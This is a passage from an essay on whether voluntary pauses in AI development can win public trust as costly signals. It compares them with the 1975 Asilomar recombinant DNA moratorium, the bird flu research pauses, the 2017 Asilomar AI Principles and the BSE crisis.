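Careless developers are more likely to pause when they have little to lose by it. A company might announce a pause when its next model is behind schedule anyway, or when it is short of computing power. Even a company with no interest in safety might sometimes profit from withholding a model, because competitors can use a released model to train cheap imitations, a problem for AI companies that Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* discusses. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's cyberattack capabilities, as the University of Maryland's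 *The Deferral Trap* describes. Anthropic may have been entirely sincere, but the commercial reason to withhold the model makes it harder for outsiders to tell.

A pause is also weaker evidence that a developer is careful when it is made under outside pressure. If a regulator is about to intervene or the staff are threatening to resign, careless developers will pause too. Berg's point about taking the initiative applies here, since a pause that nobody has demanded yet is better evidence than one that comes after a scandal.

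A pause also needs outside verification, because a company can announce that it has stopped training large models and carry on in a data centre that no outsider may enter. It would then give up nothing and risk only that an employee will talk. FLI suggested defining the pause by the amount of computation in a training run and asked for oversight of large pools of computing power, which would give inspectors something to measure.

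FLI also wanted all the companies to commit together, because it thought they wanted to pause but felt pressure to compete. This makes sense as safety policy, since a careful company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a careless one. But a joint pause is a weaker signal, because each company gives up less by pausing. Suppose that 20 per cent of careful developers and only 2 per cent of careless ones would pause alone, but 90 and 70 per cent would pause under a joint agreement. Starting again from *p* = 0.4, a lone pause raises the probability that a developer is careful to 0.87, while joining the agreement raises it only to 0.46. Far more developers pause under the agreement, but the public learns much less about whether each one is careful.

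FLI's promise that a pause will accelerate progress could similarly weaken the pause as a signal of trustworthiness, because careless developers who expect to benefit would have a reason to pause too. But a pause can benefit careful developers and still be a credible signal, as long as careless developers gain less from it. A careful developer might value what it learns about the model's dangers during the pause, whereas a careless one would get only the delay and perhaps some goodwill.

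Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If newspapers and investors started to reward pauses, companies would learn to schedule them for convenient moments, and pauses would become a less reliable signal.

### A pause is also news about danger

When the scientists who know a technology best stop working on it, observers may reasonably conclude that the scientists are acting responsibly, that the technology is dangerous, or both.

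A pause could lead a person to trust the scientists more but support their research less. Suppose observers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the research is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that careful developers pause 95 per cent of the time if it is and 45 per cent of the time if it isn't, which averages out at the 60 per cent used above, while careless developers pause 10 per cent of the time either way. After a pause, the probability that the developer is careful rises from 40 to 80 per cent, and the probability that the research is dangerous rises from 30 to 44 per cent.

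Experiments on precautions against mobile phone radiation give some idea of whether real people react like this. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave 246 Austrians, mostly young, a short text stating that existing exposure limits were adequate. Some versions added a precaution, such as keeping phone masts away from schools, and people who read those versions felt more threatened. In a second experiment with 84 people, the added precaution was to involve residents in choosing sites for the masts. This did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

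Later work makes this look less alarming. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* summarises a 2020 review in which precautionary advice slightly raised people's sense of risk from phones and masts and had inconsistent effects on trust. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger preregistered experiment with 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. Simple advice on reducing exposure had little effect on worry or trust. Trust averaged 4.42 out of 7 with the advice and 4.44 without it. The advice did make people think that phones were more dangerous for anyone who took no precautions. Adding an explanation of what "precaution" means made people more worried than the basic text did, so better wording may not fix the problem.

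None of these precautions require much sacrifice from the authorities, so the signalling model would not predict a large gain in trust from them. A text that calls the limits adequate and then recommends extra protection may also sound contradictory. Scientists who stop their own experiments would at least act consistently with what they say about the danger.

Research on COVID-19 vaccines found the predicted split between trust and support. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's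 *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows frank information "reason-based" and argues that authorities can still explain to such people why vaccination may be worthwhile.

This is the best experimental evidence that an unwelcome message can raise trust in the people who deliver it, although it concerns frank information from health authorities rather than a pause by AI companies. It also suggests that a pause might bring one of FLI's two benefits without the other, since greater trust in AI scientists after a pause might lead the public to demand a longer one.

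### Pausing and asking others to pause

Much of this argument applies only to people who stop their own work. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, by the linguist Brigitte Nerlich (Making Science Public, 2026), compares the original conference with a fiftieth-anniversary meeting on biotechnology. It draws on a distinction from the philosophy of language between commissives, such as promises, which place an obligation on the speaker, and directives, which try to get someone else to act. In 1975 the biologists committed themselves not to proceed without certain safeguards. The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties", defined as humble but urgent requests for engagement. Each needed the support of only a tenth of the participants, and those who signed did not promise to do anything themselves.

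Nerlich adds that a regulator can turn a commitment into a rule, as the US National Institutes of Health did in 1976, but that a plea contains nothing to turn into one. The second claim seems too strong, because a government can act on a well-drafted request. But she is right that it is harder to hold anyone to a plea.

By this standard, FLI's letter was a plea. FLI said that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors", so most signatories had no large training run to give up. Some of them may have risked ridicule or the goodwill of colleagues, so their signatures are some evidence that they were sincere, but not that the companies training the models are careful.

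A company leader who asks the whole industry to slow down while his own company continues gives the public even less reason to trust him, because a careless leader would also want competitors to stop. He could earn more trust by promising to pause if named competitors do the same and letting outsiders verify the pause. He could also ask for a law that would bind his own company, although he gives up less if he expects the law to fail.

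Nerlich complains that at both conferences the scientists decided what responsibility meant and performed it, while the public mainly watched. A better signal would not fix this, because someone who accepts that AI researchers are sincere may still object that nobody asked her whether to pause or when to start again.

### Could openness earn the same trust?

A developer could keep working while publishing reports of its accidents and letting outsiders test its models. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) proposes incident sharing and auditing, among other mechanisms, so that developers "can earn trust - if they are trustworthy". Petersen and colleagues also found that candour raised trust when nobody had halted anything. If openness works, a pause seems to give up a lot of work for the same result.

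For ordinary risks this objection is probably right. But disclosure can mislead too. Rosenstock points out that companies can publicise a product's good score on one measure and omit its poor score on a related one without saying anything untrue. Openness can also make a pause more necessary. If a company published a test showing that its new model helps novices make a dangerous virus, and then released the model on schedule, readers would learn that the company is honest and that they should not trust it with their safety. The public needs to know both what the company found and what it is prepared to do about it.

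A pause needs openness more than openness needs a pause, since outsiders who cannot see inside a company cannot tell whether it has stopped.

### Is it public relations?

If a company pauses to win trust, a critic can say it only wants a better image. When Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

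Nobody can inspect a company's motives directly, and they are usually mixed. Berg admits that the biologists at Asilomar had a stake in seeing their science proceed and in not leaving the rules to others. The signalling argument allows for mixed motives. It depends on whether a company that cared only about its image would have made the same sacrifice. If the pause meant giving up a year of revenue, such a company may well have refused.

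A voluntary pause can earn trust only if it is expensive and accomplishes something. A company that halts a project for six weeks, does no safety research and then announces that it is resuming gives the public no reason to trust it more. The company would be more convincing if it named the danger at the outset, said which experiments would settle the question and published the results, including any that justified a longer pause. Trust would then be a by-product of work that was worth doing anyway.

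### Resuming and breaking a pause

A developer that promises to pause and then breaks that promise may end up less trusted than if it had never promised, particularly if trust is easier to destroy than to create.

CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, lists "tying hands" among its types of costly signal, in which someone makes a public commitment and will face a penalty for backing down. A promise to pause would be worthless if the company could break it without penalty. CSET distinguishes tying hands from installment costs, which the sender keeps incurring over time, as a company does when it loses sales in each month of a pause. A pledge to pause in future is backed only by the penalty for breaking it, so it is weaker evidence than a pause that has already cost the company several months of sales.

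That penalty may turn out to be too small. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They identify a power shift problem, in which the gains from breaking a promise grow until they exceed any penalty, and a type shift problem, in which the people in charge or their aims change. They are writing about states, but companies face both problems. A young AI company can easily promise to forgo a product worth ten million dollars. Years later the product may be worth ten billion, and new investors may have replaced the founders who made the promise. A careless company could also keep minor promises for years to build a reputation, then break a major one. The public should therefore give less weight to old pledges than to recent conduct when the stakes were similar.

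Resuming work after a pause doesn't break a promise if people knew from the start when the pause would end. Vaccine research offers a loose parallel. In a two-stage experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. told some participants how uncertain the figures for a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine were. Admitting the uncertainty did no harm at first, and it partly protected confidence in the vaccine when later results were worse than expected but within the stated range. A developer might get similar protection by announcing beforehand which findings would end the pause and which would extend it.

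The hardest condition to write into a voluntary pause is the one about competitors. A company that promises to stay paused whatever its competitors do may be unable to keep that promise. If it reserves the right to resume as soon as a competitor catches up, it can probably keep its word, but a careless company could easily make the same promise.

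## What earlier research pauses did for trust

The best-known voluntary pause in science began in July 1974, when molecular biologists agreed to stop some of their experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They ended it in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference in California. People who want a pause in AI development often point to this episode, and Paul Berg later recalled that it had won the public's trust. But what he and others wrote in the 1970s casts doubt on that recollection.

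### From one experiment to a worldwide halt

In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at the course, feared that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people and telephoned Berg to dissuade him. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, Berg was indignant but backed away from the experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that he could not say for certain that he and his staff would be safe.

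Two years later, Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco developed a much simpler way to splice DNA. Scientists began calling Berg for materials, and he found that some wanted to do "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the danger at all. In June 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

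The committee published its letter in July 1974. Berg and ten colleagues signed it, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might create antibiotic-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting to assess the risks.

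Nobody could enforce this request, but scientists complied with it. Cook-Deegan (1997), in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission, knew of no violation during the voluntary phase. Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the pause, although many scientists doubted the concerns behind it and disliked how the committee had announced them.

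The pause was a fairly convincing signal because scientists gave something up. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, notes that they put important experiments on hold. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and the committee kept its list of experiments to pause short, partly to make other scientists more likely to accept it.

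### Who went to Asilomar, and what they left out

Berg's committee invited 150 people to Asilomar, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists, but the group also included a few lawyers and government officials, and 16 reporters, who agreed not to file stories until the meeting was over. Critics cited by Grace complained that the organisers had left out experts in health and environmental science, whose knowledge was relevant and who had less to gain from the research.

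The organisers limited the agenda to the danger that a harmful organism might escape from a laboratory. They excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, although one working group still called for a treaty against military uses. Berg and Singer later wrote that they had deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions because time was short and the applications seemed speculative and remote.

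Some people objected at the time. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, quotes a letter that Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, sent to Berg shortly before the conference. Quade wrote that scientists themselves had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. At the conference, the law professor Alexander Capron told the biologists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. This fits Baier's point that people trust someone with some matters and not others.

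Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organisers, thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They were probably right that it could not have agreed on much else, since 150 people were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human genes in four days. But the public soon began asking the questions that the organisers had set aside.

On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable if an accident hurt someone. According to Grace, this frightened the audience and helped push it towards agreeing on rules. That fear makes the agreement weaker evidence of goodwill.

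The organisers worked through the night on a statement that sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. They had hoped to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and backed the statement overwhelmingly. The organisers then edited the text, which annoyed some who had voted for it, and refused to publish one working group's dissenting view at length. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suspected the organisers feared that a show of disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control. If he was right, the public got an exaggerated impression of how much the experts agreed.

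The NIH's advisory committee adopted the draft as interim rules almost at once, and the NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. Physical precautions ranged from standard laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving (P4). For some experiments scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only those who received NIH money, but most of the field did.

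### Did the biologists win the public's trust?

Berg said in 2004 that "we gained the public's trust". The National Library of Medicine agrees that the scientists' efforts did much to ease public concern. The main evidence for this view is that Congress never passed a law to restrict the research.

Members of Congress tried to regulate recombinant DNA, introducing 16 bills by 1978. Under Representative Richard Ottinger's proposal, scientists who broke the NIH guidelines could be fined up to $50,000 and imprisoned. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member commission, mostly non-scientists, to license laboratories. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, the city council halted the research for a time in 1976 and had a citizens' board study it. In March 1977 protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences, singing "We shall not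 be cloned" and waving a banner with a quotation from Hitler about creating the perfect race. They objected to human genetic engineering, one of the subjects the organisers had kept off the agenda at Asilomar.

Berg did not feel trusted in 1977. He wrote to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues, and complained to a California legislator that the matter was "riddled with intrigue, distrust, and cynicism". When the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him on television whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. Watson called the moratorium a "silly emotional response" and thought himself a "jackass" for signing the letter.

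These statements are better evidence of what the public felt in the 1970s than Berg's 2004 article, which he wrote almost thirty years later, knowing that the technology had turned out to be safe. But he was under great strain in 1977, and a scientist who faces hostile hearings may overestimate how many people are hostile. Baltimore later said that he and his colleagues all came to believe things would have been much worse if they had kept quiet. That may be true, since a reporter could have exposed the danger instead, but no one can check it.

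The protests are also ambiguous evidence of distrust. Berg and his colleagues had announced that their own experiments might be dangerous, and many people evidently believed them. A Cambridge resident who opposed the new laboratory because of the 1974 letter was in one sense trusting the biologists who wrote it. But the protesters and legislators refused to accept that the biologists should also decide what to do about the danger. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate turned in these years to regulation, the autonomy of science and the public's part in decisions.

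The failure of the bills is ambiguous too, because legislators could have dropped them without trusting the biologists more than before. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill under pressure from scientists, according to Distillations, and the campaign for a law lost strength as no one came to harm. By early 1978 Berg could count more than 250 studies without any sign of danger. Grace reports that he himself believed people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products. Congress also had less reason to act once the NIH had rules and could withhold money from anyone who broke them.

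Opinion polls would be a better test, but no pollster seems to have asked Americans about molecular biologists both before the 1974 letter and after Asilomar. The General Social Survey has measured Americans' confidence in the people running the scientific community since 1973. The share with a great deal of confidence stayed near 40 per cent through the 1970s, which gives no sign of a large change in trust in scientists generally. But a poll this broad could easily miss a change in trust in one small field.

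In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, published a national survey on biotechnology. Most respondents wanted research on genetic engineering to continue, though about half thought its products were at least somewhat likely to endanger people or the environment. The agency interviewed people more than a decade after Asilomar and had no earlier survey for comparison, so the results cannot show how the pause affected trust. Berg's claim that the pause gained the public's trust is therefore based on his own impression and the failure of the bills.

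### The breach at UCSF

Scientists kept to the pause, but in early 1977 two researchers at UCSF broke the guidelines that replaced it. One of them, Axel Ullrich, cloned the gene for rat insulin, the first mammalian gene ever cloned. He used a carrier molecule that the NIH's committee had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan thinks Ullrich, who had come from Germany only six months before, did not at first understand the difference.

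After the laboratory learned of the mistake, Ullrich's department chair discussed it with the deputy director of the NIH, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with a certified carrier. On 23 May the laboratory's directors announced the achievement at a press conference and did not mention the breach. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, revealed the breach on 30 September, and Senate hearings followed in November.

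The experiment had put nobody at risk. The uncertified carrier, which the NIH certified in July, was safer than the one Ullrich used afterwards. The story would probably have sounded like a minor mix-up if the directors had told it in May, but by September it sounded like concealment. How much the laboratory hid was still in dispute twenty years later, when a federal court was hearing a case about the patent on the gene. The trial judge had questioned what the university's and the NIH's investigators concluded in 1977.

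Cook-Deegan still judged the guidelines a remarkable success. He counted only one other real violation, by the physician Martin Cline, who in 1980 deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. Cline lost his post as department chair and several grants. Scientists followed the guidelines at first because they feared the hazard. Later they also understood that a breach could undermine public faith and threaten their research. The wish to keep public trust therefore seems to have made biologists more careful to follow the guidelines, even if doing so did not earn them much trust.

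He doubted that such restraint would survive much stricter or longer-lasting limits. He thought scientists would wait for a while during a race for discoveries, but would not accept a permanent brake if they came to see the risk as speculative. He also warned that politicians sometimes call a ban a moratorium. Congress and successive administrations withheld federal money from most research on human embryos and fetuses for much of the period from 1974 to 1997, usually under nominally temporary rules. Private clinics kept working on in vitro fertilisation, and the government could neither control nor monitor that work because it wasn't funding it.

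Cook-Deegan was more impressed by the NIH committee set up to oversee recombinant DNA, which later reviewed gene therapy. It met in public with reporters present, rotated its members and avoided appointing direct competitors of the scientists under review. By the end of 1996 it had considered 149 gene therapy proposals. The committee gave people years of evidence about how biologists behaved, much more than a seven-month pause could.

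### Did self-regulation breed distrust later?

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, thinks Asilomar did lasting damage. In a January 2025 *Science* article, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argued that scientists who govern themselves may secure the public's acquiescence and their own autonomy for a while, but that the practice has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust".

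Some later events fit his argument. Capron organised another meeting at Asilomar in 2000, where many of the original organisers agreed that their model no longer suited new technologies. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarises the reasons. Opinion about biotechnology had become polarised, companies had a large stake in genetics, and the disputes of the 1990s over genetically modified food had shown that scientists could not calm people just by telling them that an organism was safely contained. The objectors cared about commercial and ethical consequences, which the scientists of 1975 had treated as outside their subject. When biotechnologists gathered in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, campaign groups from around the world warned against letting scientists regulate their own research (CSNN, 2025).

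But this sequence of events does not show that Asilomar caused the distrust. Berg pointed out that some countries that banned genetically modified food accepted medicines made with the same techniques. If Asilomar had simply made people distrust genetic engineers, they should have been wary of the medicines too. Perhaps they accepted the medicines because the benefit to patients was obvious, while the benefit of modified food went mostly to farmers and seed companies. Hurlbut's thesis plausibly explains why critics of biotechnology remain suspicious of expert self-government, but there is no comparison group of countries or technologies in which the public took part from the start.

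Historians and scientists still disagree about what Asilomar was. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports the competing views that the historian Luis Campos described at the anniversary meeting. Some people remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government. Others, like Watson, remember it as a needless disruption of good research, and still others as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. A developer that pauses work on AI should expect all of these reactions, whatever its reasons.

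### The bird flu pauses

The closest repeat of the 1974 moratorium came in 2012. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that might help someone copy the work. On 20 January 2012, during a public row, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. They ended it on 23 January 2013, just over a year later.

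The researchers paused for longer than they had promised, which counts in their favour. However, they paused only after they had made the viruses and others had objected, so the public had less reason to credit them with foresight. By the time they resumed, both groups had published their results in full. When they announced the pause, they said that scientists needed to explain the benefits of the research and the safety measures more clearly. That comes close to the deficit model, and clearer explanations would not have satisfied critics who understood the research well and thought that nobody should do it.

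In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, had raised doubts about safety. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a new process for reviewing such proposals. Researchers who depended on federal money had little choice about stopping, so they could not show much goodwill by doing so. Like the earlier limits on embryo research, the pause did not restrict privately funded work.

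No survey seems to have measured trust in virologists before and after either pause. The dispute over such experiments returned with much more force during the argument about the origins of COVID-19, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. The pandemic would have revived the dispute whatever virologists had done in 2012, so its return does not prove that the pauses failed. But it does make them hard to cite as examples of how to win lasting trust.

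### How much does AI resemble recombinant DNA?

Grace asked whether Asilomar was similar enough to work on AI risk to offer lessons for it. She compared them on features that seem to make AI safety work unlikely to succeed, and found that in both cases the danger was new, hard to assess and too serious to learn about by trial and error. She also found two main differences. Leading biologists had raised the alarm about their own field, while AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk. The biologists were also worried about experiments they could already do, while most people working on AI risk were preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away.

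Both differences between AI and recombinant DNA have shrunk since Grace wrote in 2015. In 2023 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, backed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, and many AI researchers now expect serious dangers within a few years.

The comparison has become weaker in other respects. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Connecticut Public (2025) that so few people did recombinant DNA work in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thought that a small field with less competition made agreement easier. The biologists also depended on one funder that could make their guidelines compulsory. AI companies pay for their own research, compete hard, and would have to persuade rivals in several countries to stop.

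Grace also reports that Berg, Watson and the biochemist Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. This bias would matter in any field. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that researchers who believed in their mission to control cancer ought to accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. A company researcher who thinks her AI model will cure diseases could sincerely reason the same way about risks to people she has never met.

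The lesson of Asilomar is limited mainly because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe. Grace could not tell whether the biologists would have halted a large part of their science if the danger had looked worse, since many wanted to continue and some thought nobody should ever restrict research. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed. If a modified organism had escaped and killed people in 1978, Asilomar might now be a well-known example of reckless self-regulation, even though the scientists would have behaved the same way.

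### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which would call for a pause in AI training six years later, held its own conference at Asilomar. The invited researchers, entrepreneurs and experts in law, ethics and economics produced 23 voluntary principles for developing AI. Thousands of people and organisations have since signed them.

Blue and Hogan argue that the institute repeated the worst feature of the 1975 conference by letting the people who were building the technology, and who stood to profit from it, decide what counted as a problem. The institute published the talks, but the public had no say in the agenda. Blue and Hogan list Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender, who had studied harms such as racial bias, among the critics of AI who were absent.

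Blue and Hogan's charge that the 2017 meeting copied the 1975 one fits who was invited better than what was discussed. The biologists in 1975 focused on immediate dangers from their experiments and postponed discussion of more remote ones. The 2017 participants, Blue and Hogan say, concentrated on future machines more intelligent than people and neglected harms that AI was already doing. Someone who had lost a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm would have found little discussion of such harms there. But Blue and Hogan call risks from advanced AI a distraction without showing that the risks are small. A reader could accept everything they write about participation and still want experts to study the risk of extinction.

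They also see such principles as a way for industry to keep control and avoid regulation. That view is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 letter, in which it called for new regulators and oversight of large pools of computing power. A simpler weakness is that signing the principles required almost no sacrifice. Many are too vague to break, and nobody had to stop an experiment to sign, so a signature was weak evidence that the signer would be careful.

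### Which cases met Berg's conditions?

Berg named several conditions that he thought had made the 1975 Asilomar conference succeed. None of the later cases met more than a few of them, and Asilomar itself did not meet them all.

| Berg's condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | US funding pause, 2014–17 | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists raised the danger before others did | Yes | Mostly not | No, the government acted | Partly |
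| They gave up work of their own accord | Yes, for about seven months | Yes, for a year | No, they lost funding | No |
| Reporters could watch and criticise | Yes, but they published only afterwards | Partly | Partly | Partly, the talks are public |
| The matter was settled before opposition hardened | The rules were, the politics were not | No | No | No |
| Commercial interests were weak | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
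| There was no deep ethical conflict | Only within a narrow agenda | No | No | No |

Some commercial interests existed even in 1974. Cernea Clark notes that Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their technique the same year they signed the letter, and in 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech. But most of the scientists worked in publicly funded laboratories. In 2008 Berg wrote that such scientists should seek common ground with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate the development of the most capable AI models.

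Berg may have been too pessimistic about companies. Grace found that biotechnology firms, though not obliged to follow the NIH guidelines, followed them more rigorously than most universities did, because the firms had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. But a public body had already written those detailed rules and was enforcing them on most of the field. AI companies that pause voluntarily have to write their own rules and persuade the public that they are following them.

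## How scientists lost and regained trust after harm

In 1955 a faulty polio vaccine paralysed children in the United States, and health authorities had to regain the public's trust. Parents were soon queuing for the vaccine again. British officials faced the same task in 1996, when they concluded that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, but four years later a parliamentary committee was still describing a "crisis of trust". The biologists of Asilomar never had to regain trust after an accident, because recombinant DNA never made anyone ill.

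### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. It had spread because manufacturers put the remains of other animals into cattle feed. Over the next ten years, according to a later public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, the government told people that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

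The first of these messages was true for years, but it proved very little. The human form of the disease takes so long to appear that there would probably have been no known cases in 1990 even if beef was dangerous. The scientists who advised the government in 1989 thought a risk to people was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning.

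On 20 March 1996 the British health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal, and had probably caught it through exposure to BSE. The BSE Inquiry recorded more than 80 cases by September 2000, and the British total eventually reached 178.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that ministers and officials did not lie. They believed the risk to people from BSE was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry also rejected the suspicion that the agriculture ministry, which looked after both farmers and consumers, had favoured the farmers. But it called the government's campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that after Dorrell's announcement "the public felt that they had been betrayed".

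Officials kept the disease quiet for about six months after they discovered it. After that, Phillips told The Independent, they concealed nothing but failed to give a balanced picture of the risk. They often said that beef was safe without explaining that this depended on removing the parts of the animal most likely to carry infection. As a result, the people who had to carry out and enforce such precautions did not hear that human lives might depend on them, and some did the work less carefully than they should have.

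The officials believed beef was safe, but to keep people calm, they left out what they knew about the limits of their evidence. In O'Neill's terms, this was neither plain deception nor a simple honest mistake. A shopper who would have stopped buying beef if she had heard the scientists' warning could fairly feel that officials had made the decision for her.

The government itself disclosed the link to human disease soon after its scientists found it. It got little credit for this because the announcement contradicted ten years of its assurances. The government then banned older cattle from the food supply and tightened the rules on feed. In 2000 it moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, separate from the farming ministry, which held its board meetings in public. At a discussion recorded in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001),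 Phillips said the lessons included better surveillance of animal disease and open communication with the public.

It is hard to tell how well these measures restored trust. Beef sales fell by about 40 per cent immediately after the announcement and largely recovered within a few years, but beef was also cheaper, and people may have relied on the new controls without thinking any better of the officials. Ian Langford, a statistician at the University of East Anglia, told The Telegraph (2000) that it might take decades for people to trust what the government said about food safety again.

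### A crisis of trust in scientists?

In 2000 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Science and Society*, which treated BSE as part of a wider problem. The report began by saying that BSE had "rocked" public confidence in scientific advice to the government (quoted in India Environment Portal's *Demystifying science*, 2000). The committee's chairman, Lord Jenkin, told a meeting of the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) that it was also thinking of the row over genetically modified (GM) food and Shell's plan to sink Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. A government survey on biotechnology had shown mistrust and even hostility towards scientists and regulators.

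The committee called for a "new mood for dialogue", in which scientists would listen as well as talk. The government welcomed this rejection of the deficit model. Twenty years later, experts told Research Professional News (*Twenty years after influential Lords report*) that universities and research funders were still ignoring some of the recommendations. Robert Winston, a fertility scientist and member of the Lords, said that people still did not trust scientists.

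Opinion polls do not support Winston's claim or, on the whole, the committee's diagnosis. The polling company Ipsos has asked Britons since 1997 whether they generally trust scientists to tell the truth. In 1997, a year after Dorrell's announcement, 63 per cent said they did, while about one in eight trusted government ministers. Trust in scientists stayed near that level until 2003 and was above 80 per cent by the late 2010s.

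Ipsos did not ask about scientists before 1997, so trust in them could have fallen in 1996 without anyone measuring it. The question also covers all scientists, and people may have thought much less of those who advised on food. But the pattern fits the inquiry's statement that BSE had damaged confidence in "government pronouncements about risk". When ministers relay scientists' advice to the public, the scientists can lose trust because of how the ministers word it.

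### How much of the resistance to GM food came from BSE?

Many people in government and industry attributed the British reaction to GM food in the late 1990s to BSE. Officials had said beef was safe and turned out to be wrong, so on this view the public no longer believed them about GM soya. Langford thought successive food crises had made consumers suspicious of almost any new food technology.

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that BSE turned the British public against GM food. In February 1996, the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. BSE became a human disaster the following month, yet the paste sold well for more than two years. Sales collapsed only after August 1998, when the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The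 Royal Society judged his experiments flawed, but by early 1999 newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets were taking GM ingredients off their shelves.

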